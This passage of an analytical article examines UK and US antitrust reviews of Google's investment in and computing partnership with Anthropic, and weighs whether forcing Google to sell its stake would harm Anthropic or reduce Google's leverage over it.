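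That criticism is less fair to the UK test, which does take supply and funding into account. The CMA says its guidance also allows it to consider whether a company avoids certain strategies because they might cause conflict with an investor. Outsiders find this kind of influence hardest to see, but the CMA had internal documents to help it detect such influence.

The UK review had other weaknesses. It covered the partnership only as it stood at the time, and Anthropic's minimum spending with Google has since grown about fortyfold, from the $3 billion in the FTC's study to $121.3 billion. The CMA also learned of the side letter only in April 2024, eighteen months after the companies signed the first version, and only because it was investigating Amazon's partnership with Anthropic. An authority that relies on opening cases itself can easily miss private agreements.

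A test of control also leaves out some possible harms. Google could learn about Anthropic's plans from its computing orders, or give other AI developers less capacity, without influencing any of Anthropic's decisions. The FTC's staff raised both concerns. They had some evidence for the first, because internal documents described cloud companies getting non-public insight into their partners' computing needs. One company compared its partnership to a crystal ball that showed what AI infrastructure would be needed in future. The staff raised the second only as a possibility and did not try to measure the effect on competition.

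### Would a forced sale hurt Anthropic?

Anthropic's warning was plausible in early 2025. Google's stake was worth roughly $7 billion to $9 billion, at least twice as much as Anthropic raised in its March round. Investors who bought the stake would have paid Google, and might have had less to invest in Anthropic. A seller with a deadline also tends to get a poor price, and a poor price for Google's stake could have lowered the price of Anthropic's next round.

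Some evidence goes against it. FTX's bankruptcy estate had to sell its Anthropic shares in 2024, and Anthropic still reached a valuation of $61.5 billion a year later. But that holding was worth much less than Google's, and the estate did not have to sell it all at once. Anthropic also had an interest in keeping a rich investor.

Anthropic argued more broadly in its May 2025 brief that, without partnerships like the one with Google, only the largest technology companies, Google included, could develop the most advanced AI. This argument was more convincing in 2023, when Anthropic needed a backer to replace FTX, than it is now. Investors other than Google supplied about 85% of the nearly $200 billion of stock that Anthropic sold between April and November 2026. Anthropic could probably find the money elsewhere today, but it would struggle to replace Google's chips.

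A forced sale would be easier now that the shares trade on a stock market, though selling so many quickly would still push the price down.

Selling the shares would do little to reduce the leverage that worries critics, because the computing contract would remain. Google would still be Anthropic's supplier and competitor, but it would no longer lose money when Anthropic's shares fell. Limiting how Google uses information from Anthropic's orders, or how it divides scarce chips between its own Gemini models and its customers, would address that leverage more directly.
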